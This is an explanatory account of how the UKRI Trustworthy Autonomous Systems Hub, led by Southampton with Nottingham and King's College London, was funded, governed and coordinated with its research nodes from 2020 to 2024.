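# The UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub: how Southampton, Nottingham and King's College London ran it, 2020 to 2024

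## Setting up the hub: the call, the three universities and the money

The UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub, or TAS Hub, was the coordinating centre of a British research programme on making autonomous systems trustworthy. The University of Southampton led it from September 2020 to August 2024, with the University of Nottingham and King's College London as partners. The whole programme cost about £33 million in public money, most of which went to other research groups, called nodes, that each studied one aspect of trustworthiness.

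The hub took a broad view of autonomous systems. In his abstract for the University of Edinburgh's *Governance Node Seminar*, Joel Fischer of Nottingham described them as systems of software, machines and people that can act with little or no human supervision. That description covers both self-driving cars and algorithms that make decisions about people. Fischer's examples of such systems going wrong ranged from the downgrading of British pupils' A-level (school-leaving) results to fatal accidents.

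UKRI (2021) wrote that industry already used autonomous systems under specific, controlled conditions, but that among many people and many more variables they could behave in unexpected and harmful ways. Such harm could also stop the technology from spreading, so UKRI wanted safer systems partly because it wanted more of them in use.

### The funder and the fund

UKRI (UK Research and Innovation) is the public body that combines the country's seven research councils, the university funder Research England, and Innovate UK, which works with businesses. One of the councils, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), managed the TAS programme on UKRI's behalf. The money came from the Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF), which had £831 million for 34 programmes on subjects from clean air to chronic pain.

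The fund had three aims: more research across disciplines, closer links to the government's own research priorities, and quicker responses to new opportunities. According to the *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF) Final Evaluation* (2026), which the consultancy Technopolis wrote for UKRI, the fund filled a gap for programmes of £10 million or more when existing budgets were mostly committed. The money was also "neutral" because no single council owned it, and councils told the evaluators that they guarded their own shares less than usual. The TAS programme suited the fund well. EPSRC led it, and its partners, according to Technopolis' technical annex, *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF) evaluation* (2026), were the arts and humanities council, the science facilities council, Innovate UK and four parts of government, including the Ministry of Defence.

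UKRI chose the programmes centrally but left their design to the councils, so EPSRC and its partners came up with the plan of one hub and several nodes. This structure was not unusual, as UKRI's *Strategic Priorities Fund* page also describes a circular economy programme with five research centres and an "integration hub".

What EPSRC hoped to get from the plan is fairly clear from the programme's three objectives, as UKRI set them out in 2021:

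- coordination and collaboration: a connected UK research community across disciplines;
- creativity and multi-disciplinarity: fundamental research of world standing, with benefits for real applications;
- advocacy and engagement: a "clear single point of contact" for regulators, companies and others who needed the expertise.

Specialist groups can deliver the second of these aims on their own, but they can't easily deliver the first or the third, because a regulator with a question about drones doesn't want to have to contact seven universities. King's College London's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub* (2022) lists nearly the same three aims, including the research one, as the hub's own core objectives. The hub therefore took on the whole programme's aims, while others held most of the research money.

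### From an idea to a winner

The programme began as an idea submitted to EPSRC's *Big Ideas initiative*, through which researchers can propose new areas for the council to support. The initiative provides no funding itself. EPSRC keeps a bank of ideas and draws on it when bidding for extra funds. Most ideas are never used in a bid, but EPSRC used this one to secure £33 million from the SPF. The money is awarded by open competition, so the people who submit an idea have no claim to it.

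UKRI introduced the competition at a one-day town hall meeting on 18 October 2019. Academics from several disciplines attended, along with people from industry and government. According to EPSRC's *Equality Impact Assessment* for a later call, the meeting was meant to publicise the funding and broker new collaborations, so that bids would meet the requirement to be multidisciplinary. Applicants did not have to attend.

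The hub call was open by the end of that month, according to an EPSRC update attached to UKCRC's *Minutes of the 52nd meeting of the UK Computing Research Executive Committee* (2019). The drone trade association ARPAS-UK reproduced the terms in *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*. UKRI offered up to £11.7 million for one hub, for up to four years from 1 June 2020, and researchers from any discipline could lead it. An external panel first assessed outline proposals, which were due at 16:00 on 12 December 2019. Applicants who passed wrote a full proposal, which went through postal review before an interview.

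The outline deadline was 55 days after the town hall. That left little time to find lawyers, sociologists and engineers at other universities and agree on a plan worth £11.7 million, so the schedule probably favoured teams whose members already knew one another, even if the town hall helped strangers meet.

UKRI announced the winner on 4 June 2020, 25 weeks after the outlines came in and three days after the planned start date. Southampton's Gopal (Sarvapali) Ramchurn was to direct the hub. Later that month, the University of Southampton's *Chair in Emerging Technologies, Susan Gourvenec, part of leadership team* (2020) still directed readers to a "pre-launch website". *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*, from Nottingham's digital research institute, Horizon, gave the start as September 2020. The grant record at King's, *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub*, gives the dates as 1 September 2020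 to 31 August 2024. It covers only the King's share, but it names Southampton as lead and Nottingham as partner, and its opening month matches Horizon's. The hub therefore started three months late but had the full four years that the call allowed.

### What the three universities brought

The consortium had over 30 academics at launch. Each of the three universities brought a mixture of disciplines, and the mixtures overlapped.

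The University of Southampton, the lead partner, lists twelve researchers on the project. Several work on computing and artificial intelligence, but the list also includes a specialist in how automation changes human tasks, a cancer geneticist, a scholar of the ethics of war and a professor of marketing who studies luxury brands. Southampton also had a maritime interest. Susan Gourvenec, an offshore engineer, sat on the hub's executive board. According to her group's announcement, ships and underwater vehicles are a hard case because links over the horizon carry too little data for people ashore to follow a complex mission, so operators have to keep many people at sea to watch a few machines.

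The Nottingham team came from computing, engineering, law, medicine, psychology and sociology. Its lead, Derek McAuley, said in the University of Nottingham's *Nottingham experts join drive to develop Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020) that trust matters because autonomous systems bring no benefit unless people adopt them. Horizon, which he directed, compared them with genetically modified crops and fracking, whose fortunes public opinion had changed. On that view, autonomous systems need acceptance from users and the public as well as a pass in safety tests.

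King's had eleven investigators under the computer scientist Luc Moreau. The core group came from informatics, and the others came from law, digital humanities, accounting, public management, medicine and the Policy Institute, a King's centre for public policy.

The hub also started with over 60 partner organisations. The University of Southampton's *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* names thirteen of them: AXA, BAE Systems, the BBC, Boeing, IBM, JP Morgan, Microsoft Research, QinetiQ, Shell, Siemens, Thales, Unilever and the government's culture and media department (DCMS). Several are defence or aerospace firms. The announcement lists no sum of money or task for any of the thirteen, so the figure of 60 is better evidence of interest than of commitment. DCMS was an odd partner, because it was also one of the departments behind the whole programme.

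### A hub that did not choose its nodes

UKRI held a separate competition for the nodes and opened it before choosing a hub. The University of Cambridge's *Trustworthy autonomous systems* (2019), a notice for its own researchers, was posted on 12 December 2019, the day hub outlines were due. Node outlines were due on 20 February 2020, fifteen weeks before UKRI named Southampton, so applicants drew up their first plans without knowing who would coordinate them. The future hub had no part in selecting the nodes. Research Connect's *UKRI Funding Available for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Research Nodes* described the nodes as "separate entities connected to the Hub", which UKRI expected to collaborate with the hub and with one another.

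The reasons given here for selecting the nodes separately are inferred from the dates and the awards, and are not UKRI's stated reasons. The strongest is fairness, because a hub with £20.5 million to award would have had to judge its competitors and, quite possibly, its own colleagues. Separate selection also spread the work. UKRI's *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched* lists six nodes, none of them led by a hub university. Separate selection was also quick, which mattered because SPF grants came with requirements on when universities spent the money. A node competition that began only after the hub was running would have pushed the research well into 2021.

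The drawback of this arrangement was that the hub could not withhold a node's money, rewrite its plan or fill a gap in the set by choosing different nodes. UKRI left such a gap when it asked for seven nodes, including one on responsibility, but funded only the other six. It needed another call, in February 2021, to cover the subject with smaller grants (the responsibility projects), which began only in January 2022.

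UKRI set stronger requirements for collaboration in that later call. Applicants had to include a page on how they would work with the rest of the programme and with users of the research, and reviewers marked them on it. Every grant also carried a condition that the project stay aligned with the programme and work "in strategic partnership" with the hub and nodes. If a project ignored the hub, it was up to UKRI, as the funder, to enforce that condition.

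Another programme in the same fund, on protecting citizens online, planned a different model. In the plan that Technopolis summarises, a research hub would issue the research calls itself. A hub like that can shape its programme as it goes, but it has a conflict of interest because it both takes part in the programme and decides who else gets funded. The TAS Hub had a small version of this power, through a pump-priming budget for small grants to start new projects. It had to rely on persuasion and on being useful to influence the nodes.

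Choosing the hub first would have helped more if the hub had also started well before the nodes. UKRI's original dates gave it four months to prepare, from 1 June 2020 to the nodes' fixed start on 1 October. The hub's start then slipped to September. The University of Bristol's *Multidisciplinary Bristol team receives £3m to investigate trustworthiness of future robots* puts the start of its node in November, which left about two months. The later dates worked better at the end. The Bristol node's three and a half years ran to spring 2024, and the 30-month responsibility projects were due to finish at the end of June 2024. The hub ran for two months after that, but on its original schedule it would have closed a month before those projects finished.

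### The money

British research councils normally pay 80% of a university project's full economic cost (fEC). The university calculates this cost, which includes staff time, buildings and overheads as well as direct spending. A sum given "at 80% fEC" is the council's share. The £11.7 million for the hub therefore implies a full cost of about £14.6 million (11.7 ÷ 0.8), so the universities had to find roughly £2.9 million elsewhere. Press releases rounded the grant up to £12 million.

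King's put the pump-priming budget at £4 million. Stuart Middleton, a Southampton researcher on the hub's defence and security committee, put it at up to £5 million in slides for a defence workshop (Middleton, 2021). Middleton was giving the full cost, and under the same rule 80% of £5 million is £4 million. Subtracting that from the £11.7 million grant leaves £7.7 million for the hub's own staff, research, training and engagement over four years, or about £1.9 million a year across three universities. King's recorded £2,167,330 from EPSRC for its part. If that figure is on the same 80% basis, King's had a little under a fifth of the grant, or 28% of what was left after pump-priming.

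For the programme as a whole, the calls give these sums:

| UKRI's contribution, £ million | As planned, with seven nodes | With six nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Hub | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Nodes | 20.5 | about 17.6 |
| Responsibility projects | none | up to 3.0 |
| Total | 32.2 | about 32.3 |
| Full cost implied by the 80% rule | about 40.3 | about 40.3 |

The £17.6 million is an estimate, six sevenths of the node budget. The second column also assumes that the responsibility projects used the money meant for the seventh node, which the figures strongly suggest. UKRI had planned a node on responsibility at about £3 million, did not fund one, and then offered up to £3 million for research on responsibility. If that £3 million had come on top of the full £20.5 million for nodes, the total would be £35.2 million, more than any figure given for the programme.

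Published totals for the programme differ. Technopolis gives £33.9 million, the amount the SPF originally awarded. UKRI's February 2021 call gives £33.7 million, perhaps after a small cut. Most announcements give £33 million, which is one of these figures with the decimals dropped, since either would round to £34 million, the figure on UKRI's page about the fund. All of these totals are higher than the £32.2 million in the calls. Technopolis does not break its total down, so we can only guess what the other £1.7 million paid for. It could have covered the funder's costs of running and evaluating the programme, which would be an ordinary use, and some may have gone to node grants that were above the average.

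## Leading and governing the hub: directors, boards and staff

Gopal Ramchurn directed the hub from Southampton, while Derek McAuley led the Nottingham team and Luc Moreau the team at King's. By March 2024 other people held several of the senior posts, but Ramchurn was still director. Most of the hub's boards could only advise, and the funder kept the power to stop its funding.

### Ramchurn, McAuley and Moreau

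Ramchurn is a professor of artificial intelligence who works on multi-agent systems, groups of programs or robots that act on their own and exchange information. Sean Riley interviewed him in November 2020 for *What is the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub (TAS Hub) anyway?*, an episode of the hub's podcast. Ramchurn said he was studying how large teams of machines could work with large teams of people, for example how drones and ground robots could help rescuers find casualties under rubble. He said he was better known for a program that beat 99.9% of human players at fantasy football.

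He also had some management experience. According to *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), in Southampton's research magazine Re:action, he set up the university's Centre for Machine Intelligence in 2018. In June 2020 he was still directing it and was also co-director of a maritime centre.

Ramchurn also had commercial ties. He and McAuley both sat on the Technology Advisory Panel, which advises the UK's Investigatory Powers Commissioner on surveillance technology. In the panel's *Register of Interests* (2023), Ramchurn declared two company directorships and research funding, paid through the university, from AXA and Shell, which were both hub partners. Such funding is ordinary for an engineering professor, but it is a good reason for a hub to have outsiders on its board.

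McAuley came from a different part of computing. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Professor Derek McAuley FREng* describes a career spent mainly in industry, on networks and operating systems, with later work on responsible innovation. According to *Professor Derek McAuley*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, he held a chair at Glasgow and then helped to found research laboratories in Cambridge for Microsoft and Intel. By 2020 he was running Horizon, a hub in another UKRI programme, so he already knew the kind of job Ramchurn was taking on.

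Sources differ on McAuley's title in the TAS Hub. In June 2020 the University of Nottingham called him "project lead" at Nottingham. McAuley, Crabtree and colleagues (2022) gave his post as deputy director of the hub in *Response to Call for Evidence*, a submission to a parliamentary inquiry, and he used the same title in the register of January 2023. The two titles may well describe one job, since Ramchurn told Riley in 2020 that McAuley and Moreau led their own universities' groups.

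The grant record at King's College London is clearer about Moreau's role. It lists him as "primary investigator", the academic responsible for the King's share of the grant, and ten colleagues as co-investigators. He had headed the informatics department at King's since 2017. Before that, according to the University of Sussex's *Professor Luc Moreau appointed as Executive Dean of the new Faculty* (2024), he had spent 20 years in Southampton's department of electronics and computer science, where the hub was based.

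Moreau's field is provenance, the study of records that show where a piece of data came from and what happened to it. People can use these records to trace an automated decision back to its inputs. His work on standards was probably more useful experience for a hub. From 2011 to 2013 he co-chaired a working group at the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web. According to his University of Sussex biography, the group had over 50 members, including IBM, Oracle and NASA, and agreed on a common model for provenance. Moreau could not order those organisations to adopt anything, and the hub would have similarly little authority over its nodes.

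He had also been a co-investigator on Orchid, a large earlier project on teams of people and software agents. Joel Fischer, later the hub's research director, did his postdoctoral research on the same project. These links fit the idea that the short bidding timetable favoured people who already knew one another.

### Who had changed by March 2024

In June 2020 the University of Southampton announced two leaders besides Ramchurn. Susan Gourvenec was "Southampton Lead on the Executive Board". Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who had co-chaired the government's 2017 review of the AI industry, was skills director. The TAS Hub's *TAS Showcase 2024* (2024), the programme for a two-day event in London, gives mostly different names.

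| | At launch, 2020 | At the showcase, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Director | Gopal Ramchurn | Gopal Ramchurn |
| Other Southampton leaders | Susan Gourvenec, Southampton lead; Wendy Hall, skills director | Michael Boniface, impact director |
| Nottingham | Derek McAuley, project lead | Joel Fischer, research director |
| King's | Luc Moreau, primary investigator | Carmine Ventre, deputy director (misprinted as "Venture") |
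| Chair of the hub board | none announced | Andy Wright |

Hall and Gourvenec may have kept their posts even though they are not on the list of speakers. Ramchurn chaired the session on skills.

Most of the earlier titles referred to a university, while the newer ones referred to a function. Ramchurn had told Riley that the hub had three programmes: research, advocacy and engagement, and skills. He said the skills programme was the key one for him, and that research programmes of this kind did not typically include one. Hall's title matched the skills programme, Fischer's matched research, and the "impact" in Boniface's overlapped with engagement.

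The universities' pages give no dates or reasons for the changes. McAuley writes on his own website that he retired as director of Horizon in January 2024, became an emeritus professor and kept working with the hub as a freelancer. That could explain why Fischer was named as the senior Nottingham figure two months later. But Fischer's University of Nottingham biography gives no start date for his research directorship, and he may have held it alongside McAuley for years.

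Retirement was not a factor at King's. Carmine Ventre, a specialist in game theory and computational finance, joined the university in 2019 (King's College London, *Carmine Ventre*), and the grant record lists him as a co-investigator. Ventre was a deputy director of the hub while Moreau was still head of department. Sussex announced Moreau's new post seven weeks after the showcase, and he started it on 2 September 2024, two days after the hub's grant ended. Most likely, Ventre took over the hub's daily business at King's while Moreau remained formally responsible for the grant.

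Boniface also had the title of deputy director, according to the University of Southampton's undated *Professor Michael Boniface*. Each university therefore had at least one deputy director at some point, though perhaps not all three universities at the same time.

Boniface and Ventre were both investigators on the grant, and Fischer was already speaking for the hub on its podcast in November 2020. Filling senior posts from inside was quick and provided leaders who already knew the nodes, but it also meant that few of them brought a fresh view of the hub.

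### One director or three

Formally, the hub had one director, Ramchurn, and one lead university, Southampton. Ramchurn made it sound a little as if the three universities shared the direction equally when he told Riley that he directed the hub "with my colleagues" at Nottingham and King's.

There was a reasonable case for equal leadership. The hub depended on Nottingham and King's for much of its expertise in law, policy and responsible innovation, and joint directors would have made it harder for the largest partner to overrule the others. They would also have reduced the hub's dependence on one person, which grew riskier in 2023, when Ramchurn became chief executive of Responsible AI UK while still directing the hub.

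There were, however, reasons to have a single director. The hub started only about two months before the nodes, which left little time for three professors to negotiate every decision. UKRI wanted a single point of contact for outsiders, and EPSRC needed somebody to answer for the grant. A single director also offered more continuity, since McAuley retired and Ventre came forward at King's, and three equal directorships might have meant two changes at the top within four years.

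On balance, having a single director was the better choice, mainly because much of a hub's work consists of small, frequent decisions about events, calls for proposals and introductions. This arrangement worked best if the partners had real responsibilities, and by 2024 Nottingham ran research and King's had a deputy director.

The original design also helped by making Gourvenec, rather than Ramchurn, the Southampton lead on the executive board. This appears to have meant that Ramchurn did not have to speak for his own university while also acting for the whole hub. Only the board's minutes could show how often Nottingham or King's got their way when Southampton disagreed.

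### The boards and what they could decide

The executive board ran the hub. The June 2020 announcement does not set out the board's powers, but they are very unlikely to have gone beyond what the hub controlled: its staff, its own research, its training and events, and the pump-priming calls. The title "Southampton Lead" suggests that the other universities also had leads on the board, presumably McAuley and Moreau.

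The hub board was a separate body with members from outside the three universities. According to Northumbria University's *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*, Marion Oswald of Northumbria Law School joined it on 13 January 2021, four months after the hub started. Wright was its chair by March 2024. It is unclear whether the board could overrule the director. It probably questioned and advised him, since the universities employed the staff and held the grant.

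According to *The Autonomous Systems Journey from Lab to Ubiquity*, BCS's notice for a talk Wright gave that month, he had led technology strategy at BAE Systems for many years and sat on EPSRC's council. The showcase programme adds that he was a professorial fellow at Southampton. The chair of the hub's board thus had ties to one of its industrial partners, its funder and its lead university. Those ties would have helped when the hub needed an introduction, but would have been less useful when someone had to challenge Southampton.

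The hub had at least two more groups of advisers. One was a Strategic Advisory Network under Henry Tse, an engineer then at Connected Places Catapult, a British innovation centre for transport and cities. According to Connected Places Catapult's *Prof Henry Tse appointed Adjunct Professor at the University of Southampton*, he mentored hub researchers, helped their work have an impact and promoted knowledge exchange with industry. None of this work involved decisions about the hub. Southampton made him an adjunct professor because of this role, and by the 2024 showcase he was working for BAE Systems.

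The other group was an International Scientific Committee. The Cambridge computer scientist Richard Mortier listed his membership of the committee in the Technology Advisory Panel's register, so he sat on that panel with Ramchurn and McAuley while advising their hub. His entry doesn't describe the committee's work, but its name suggests that it advised on the quality of the research.

The Strategic Advisory Board, which is easy to confuse with Tse's network, advised UKRI rather than the hub. In the February 2021 conditions for the responsibility projects, UKRI described it as an external board that would advise on how to manage the whole programme and on the programme's progress towards its objectives. UKRI might invite people from the hub and nodes to the board's sessions, but they had no right to attend. UKRI wrote that it "will establish" the board, though the hub had already been running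 for five months, so either the board was late or UKRI had reused wording from the earlier grants.

Under the same conditions, EPSRC could review all or part of a grant at any time, even after the grant had ended. If the review went badly, the project could lose some or all of its funding. The universities also needed UKRI's written consent to depart from the agreed spending. These terms applied to the responsibility projects, but the hub's were probably similar, because UKRI attributed the extra conditions to the nature of SPF money.

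In practice, Ramchurn and the executive board had considerable control over the hub but very little over the rest of the programme. The funder provided most of the independent oversight. The hub's own advisers were well placed to make introductions, but several were too close to Southampton or its partners to be severe critics.

### Investigators and staff

The hub's 30 or more academics were mostly investigators, established researchers who keep their university posts and give a project part of their time. King's had eleven. The University of Southampton lists twelve on an undated page that may include later arrivals. If both counts match the team at launch, Nottingham had at least eight. One was Murray Goulden, from the school of sociology and social policy. The University of Nottingham's *Murray Goulden Co-I on newly announced Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) Hub* (2020) announced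 him as a co-investigator in November 2020.

Ramchurn told Riley that he had wanted diverse views and backgrounds from the start. He chose the team first, then asked companies, regulators and learned societies what the research programme should look like and how flexible it should be. Academics at the three universities also took on smaller duties for the hub, such as sitting on sector committees. The security node's page, TAS-S's *Advisory Group and Hub Liaison*, lists McAuley and two professors from King's as the hub's liaison team for the node.

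Larger figures for researchers cover the whole programme and do not show how many people worked for the hub itself. Middleton gave more than 130 in March 2021, and the TAS Hub's *About Us*, a page written after the programme ended, gives more than 200 at over 20 universities. The difference may reflect the responsibility projects and pump-priming grants that came in between.

The professional staff are less visible, although a coordinating centre depends on them more than an ordinary research project does. In March 2021 Lou Male was the "transformation manager". Companies and researchers wrote to her to find a collaborator through the hub or to reach its network of doctoral students. A Louise Male, almost certainly the same person, produced the podcast. Putting one manager in charge of introductions for more than 60 partners was economical and gave outsiders a name to write to, but it also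 left many of the hub's contacts with one member of staff.

The budget for such work may have grown. Re:action reported in 2023 that additional funding had brought total investment in the hub to £13.5 million, about £1.5 million more than the rounded figure at launch. The magazine did not say where the extra money came from or whether any of it paid for staff.

### Conduct, equality and diversity

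The hub also employed an equality, diversity and inclusion (EDI) officer. The showcase programme gives an email address for the post but no name. Anyone who experienced harassment at a hub event could write to the officer or speak to one of several volunteer EDI allies, who wore yellow lanyards.

The hub's anti-harassment policy covered conferences, members' meetings, exchanges within committees and anything people sent through the hub's channels, including social media. This breadth was useful because the programme was spread over 20 universities, each with its own rules for its own employees. Although the hub could not discipline a node's researchers, it could set terms for the events and mailing lists where they met. The link in the showcase programme suggests that the full code of conduct went online in November 2022, more than two years after the hub started, though this may have been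 a revised version.

Ramchurn told Re:action, his university's magazine, that all the hub's teams and research followed EDI guidelines, and that the hub had advanced the careers of younger academics and supported people from minority backgrounds. He gave no figures. At the showcase, when the hub had less than six months left, it asked everyone to fill in a voluntary, anonymous survey, partly to find gaps in its EDI work and strengthen its future plans.

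## Coordinating the programme: research nodes, funding calls and partners

The hub did not control the nodes' grants, so it had to influence them by offering contacts, shared events, access to companies and some money for small projects. This produced joint papers and a common research agenda, but the nodes still ran their own affairs. The Security node, for example, had its own advisers, industrial network and definition of an autonomous system.

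### Six nodes and a missing seventh

UKRI announced six nodes in 2020:

| Node | Lead university | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Bristol | Shane Windsor |
| Governance and Regulation | Edinburgh | Subramanian Ramamoorthy |
| Resilience | York | Radu Calinescu |
| Security | Lancaster | Neeraj Suri |
| Trust | Heriot-Watt | Helen Hastie |
| Verifiability | Leicester | Mohammad Reza Mousavi |

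The nodes were substantial organisations. The Security node (TAS-S) brought together Lancaster and Cranfield universities and had a grant of £3,011,796, according to Cranfield University's *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Security*. In its final report (TAS-S, 2024), the node counted 34 people who had worked on it, about as many as there were academics in the hub's founding team.

In February 2021, UKRI invited bids for up to four grants of £400,000 to £700,000 each, from a total of £3 million, in place of the missing node on responsibility. It gave no reason for the change, but the original bids may not have addressed the subject. UKRI told the new applicants to study responsibility in autonomous systems rather than "responsible research and innovation", the general practice of thinking about the social effects of research while doing it. Reviewers also had to check that applicants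 understood the difference. UKRI probably stressed this because it expected people to confuse the two, and it may have seen them do so in 2020.

Splitting the money let UKRI support several approaches to a subject that ranges from criminal liability to software design. It also meant the hub had to coordinate up to four more groups, each lasting only 30 months.

Descriptions of the programme continued to include the seventh node. In April 2022 King's College London still wrote that the hub would coordinate seven nodes, and a later University of Edinburgh news item, *Ram Ramamoorthy and colleagues explore specifying for trustworthiness*, listed responsibility among the nodes. The hub's logo was a large circle with seven small ones around it.

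### Liaison teams and sector committees

The hub's most direct link to the Security node was a liaison team made up of McAuley and, from King's, Luca Viganò and Jose Such. In its second annual report, the node described regular contact with them (TAS-S, 2022). A liaison team could pass on news, warn of overlaps and suggest collaborators, but it could not change the node's plans. EPSRC was closer to the node's decisions, since the node listed one of the council's staff, Cameron Ross, on its advisory group.

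The hub also had committees of "sector leads" to connect research with the industries that might use it. Middleton's slides of March 2021 listed seven key sectors: autonomous vehicles, healthcare, manufacturing and other industry, finance, connected devices at home and work, the creative industries, and defence and security. His own defence committee had five members: two from Southampton, one from King's, Hector Figueiredo from the defence company QinetiQ, and Alec Banks, a government defence scientist.

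None of the five came from a node's academic staff, which seems odd for a committee meant to connect people across a programme. But Figueiredo was also on the Security node's advisory group, so he knew what both the hub and the node were doing. This overlap may have been more useful than a formal reporting line, because he could see where a company's problem matched a node's research without waiting for a meeting.

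### Four ways to fund research

The hub had four research programmes of its own, which Middleton said complemented and integrated the nodes' work. He drew them as rings, with each programme open to a wider group than the last.

| Programme | Who could take part | What it offered |
|---|---|---|
| Agile | The hub's universities and partners | Projects within the hub |
| Integrator | The whole TAS network, including the nodes | Projects across the programme |
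| Pump-priming | Any UK research organisation | Grants of £50,000 to £150,000 |
| Grand challenges | Anyone in the world | A way to propose new research themes |

The agile projects began early, and Horizon recorded a kick-off meeting in February 2021. They were the easiest to organise because the hub was working with its own people.

Judging by its name and the groups it covered, the integrator programme fitted the hub's purpose best. It was well suited to funding joint work that neither of two nodes had planned. But Middleton gave no budget for it, and a node with £3 million of its own needed the hub's money less than a small team outside the programme did.

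The grand challenges were a source of ideas and had no separate funding. Researchers anywhere could propose a theme, much as they could through EPSRC's Big Ideas initiative. The hub, nodes and partners would then sift the proposals, and the best would become pump-priming calls, agile or integrator projects, or perhaps new UKRI calls. This was a sensible way to work with independent groups, because the hub could not direct the nodes' research but could give them a say in what it studied and funded itself.

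### What the pump-priming budget could buy

Pump-priming calls were the hub's strongest means of shaping the programme. The hub could use them to fill gaps UKRI had left when choosing the nodes, and Middleton expected later themes to come partly from reviews of the research already under way. He listed early-career projects, industry-led projects, exchanges and business incubators among the types of work the hub might support.

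The hub planned 25 to 80 projects over four years. Whether the money would stretch that far depends on how one counts it. The budget was up to £5 million at full cost, or £4 million after the usual 80% rule:

- £4 million pays for about 27 grants of £150,000 or 80 grants of £50,000;
- £5 million pays for about 33 grants of £150,000 or 100 grants of £50,000.

The £4 million version fits the plan almost exactly, which implies that the grant sizes were also set at 80% of full cost. Horizon Digital Economy Research's *TAS Hub Pump priming programme* (2021), the notice of a call that August, confirms this. A university that won the maximum grant of £150,000 therefore had to cover the remaining £37,500 of its project's £187,500 full cost.

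The August call offered eight to ten grants for 12-month projects. It asked for teams from several disciplines, "particularly from social sciences, arts and humanities", as UKRI's responsibility call had. Depending on the size of the grants, the round would have cost between £400,000 and £1.5 million, or 10% to 38% of the budget.

It is unclear how many projects the hub funded, but the timetable allows a rough estimate. The hub planned two calls a year, with the earliest projects starting in June 2021. Projects from the August call were to start nine months later, in March 2022. At that pace the hub had time for three or perhaps four rounds of year-long projects before it closed in August 2024. If each round had eight to ten grants, the total would be 24 to 40, in the lower half of the planned range.

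One project funded by a modest grant was *Kaspar Explains*, in which a robot called Kaspar explained causes and effects to autistic children. Its leader, Farshid Amirabdollahian of the University of Hertfordshire, was a new collaborator who, according to the TAS Hub, joined through pump-priming. He could have used the agile programme only if his university had been a hub partner. The project was on the agenda of a hub conference in July 2021, and he was a keynote speaker at the programme's showcase almost three years later.

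### Skills, engagement and new partners

The skills programme offered industrial internships, fellowships and a network for doctoral students, and ran a "Syllabus Lab" to develop teaching material, but there were limits to what the hub could ask of people. *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS)* (Naiseh, Bentley and Ramchurn, 2022) describes a three-hour Syllabus Lab workshop held on 14 September 2021, during the programme's All Hands Meeting. Forty experts came to hear talks from the National Health Service's AI Lab, the defence and technology company Thales and the Australian National University. Only 14 stayed for the second half, when the organisers wanted their help designing courses.

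The three organisers admitted this worried them and thought parallel sessions might have drawn people away. Researchers probably also saw teaching as somebody else's job, since their grants were for research. The 14 who stayed drafted a list of skills, from machine learning to teamwork, and recommended courses that cross disciplines. Ramchurn had called skills the key programme for him, but he couldn't get the nodes' researchers to share that priority.

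The engagement programme dealt with the public, likely users of autonomous systems, and government. One of its larger early events was a three-day conference with the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. *Trusting Machines* (Naiseh, Clark and colleagues, 2021) reports that a panel on trust included a consultant from a guide-dog charity and a director of AI at Fujitsu. The conference opened with a short film by Viganò, the Security node's liaison, and its last day included 17 research talks on health and defence. The event gave the programme's researchers an audience of doctors, officials and soldiers that most of them would have struggled to gather alone.

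The hub's number of partners grew quickly at first. The University of Southampton's *Southampton to lead £12 million platform for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020) listed over 60 at launch, and Middleton reported 78 by early 2021. He called them industry partners, although the original partners included charities, arts organisations and parts of government. He also gave a figure of more than 100 for the whole programme, which probably includes companies that had joined the nodes.

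The hub's funding seems to have attracted more interest than its other work. According to Middleton, the page on pump-priming funding had 532 visits in a week when the whole website had about 500 visitors. At the time, the hub's Twitter account had 236 followers.

### From a workshop to a joint paper

The All Hands Meeting of 14 to 16 September 2021 also led to a workshop called "Specifying for Trustworthiness", which brought together researchers from all parts of the programme. A specification is a detailed description of what a system should do, which engineers can use to build and check it. The subject suited a joint workshop because every node needed specifications, whether it worked on security, regulation or human trust.

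A speaker for each of the six nodes' subjects identified a problem, which breakout groups then discussed. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) resulted from this work and sets out ten challenges. Six come from the speakers, a seventh concerns explainability across the programme, and three deal with how specifications change, remain incomplete or conflict.

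One of their examples is the rule that British drivers should return to the left after overtaking "as soon as you can but do not cut in". A person learns what this means with practice, but a self-driving car needs something more exact. Engineers, lawyers and psychologists can all help with that problem, which shows why UKRI wanted a connected programme.

The workshop could change how a subject was framed, as it did with security. The Security node's speaker, Luke Moffat, worked in Lancaster's sociology department, so the security challenge in the paper is about how to specify security "from a social perspective", including what the public believes and fears. A workshop of security engineers would probably have produced a challenge about attacks and encryption.

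The paper has 15 authors from seven universities. They include three of the six node leaders (Windsor, Ramamoorthy and Mousavi, who had moved to King's by then) and Luc Moreau, who led the hub's team at King's. None is from Southampton or Nottingham. Five were at Bristol, including the first and last authors, who are usually the main writer and the senior researcher. It looks as if the hub provided the occasion and a node did most of the organising and writing afterwards.

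The list of shared questions was a good result for a coordinator with limited authority, but such a list is much easier to produce than shared research. Abeywickrama and colleagues deliberately left the formal methods for later. Responsibility had no speaker of its own because UKRI had planned to interview applicants for those grants only the week before.

The paper also suggests that the hub was spreading a common vocabulary. It describes autonomous systems as involving software, machines and people, the same description that Fischer and the Syllabus Lab's organisers used. The Security node instead defined autonomy by how well a system could carry out a mission without human intervention, both in its first two annual reports and in its final report of 2024.

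### The view from the Security node

TAS-S (2021) describes the Security node's work with the rest of the programme in its first year. Suri appeared on the hub's podcast and gave a seminar for the Resilience node, and his team held a workshop on surveillance with that node. Researchers from the Security and Verifiability nodes were writing a paper on checking the messages vehicles send each other. At the All Hands Meeting, members of the Security node gave talks, presented posters and advised younger researchers on funding.

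Nodes could arrange seminars without the hub, but the hub was useful when the work involved a company. In December 2021, three of the node's professors discussed security with hub staff and industrial partners. The node then worked with the hub and Thales on a short film about the node's research and an article about keeping autonomous systems secure, which drew on Thales' own examples.

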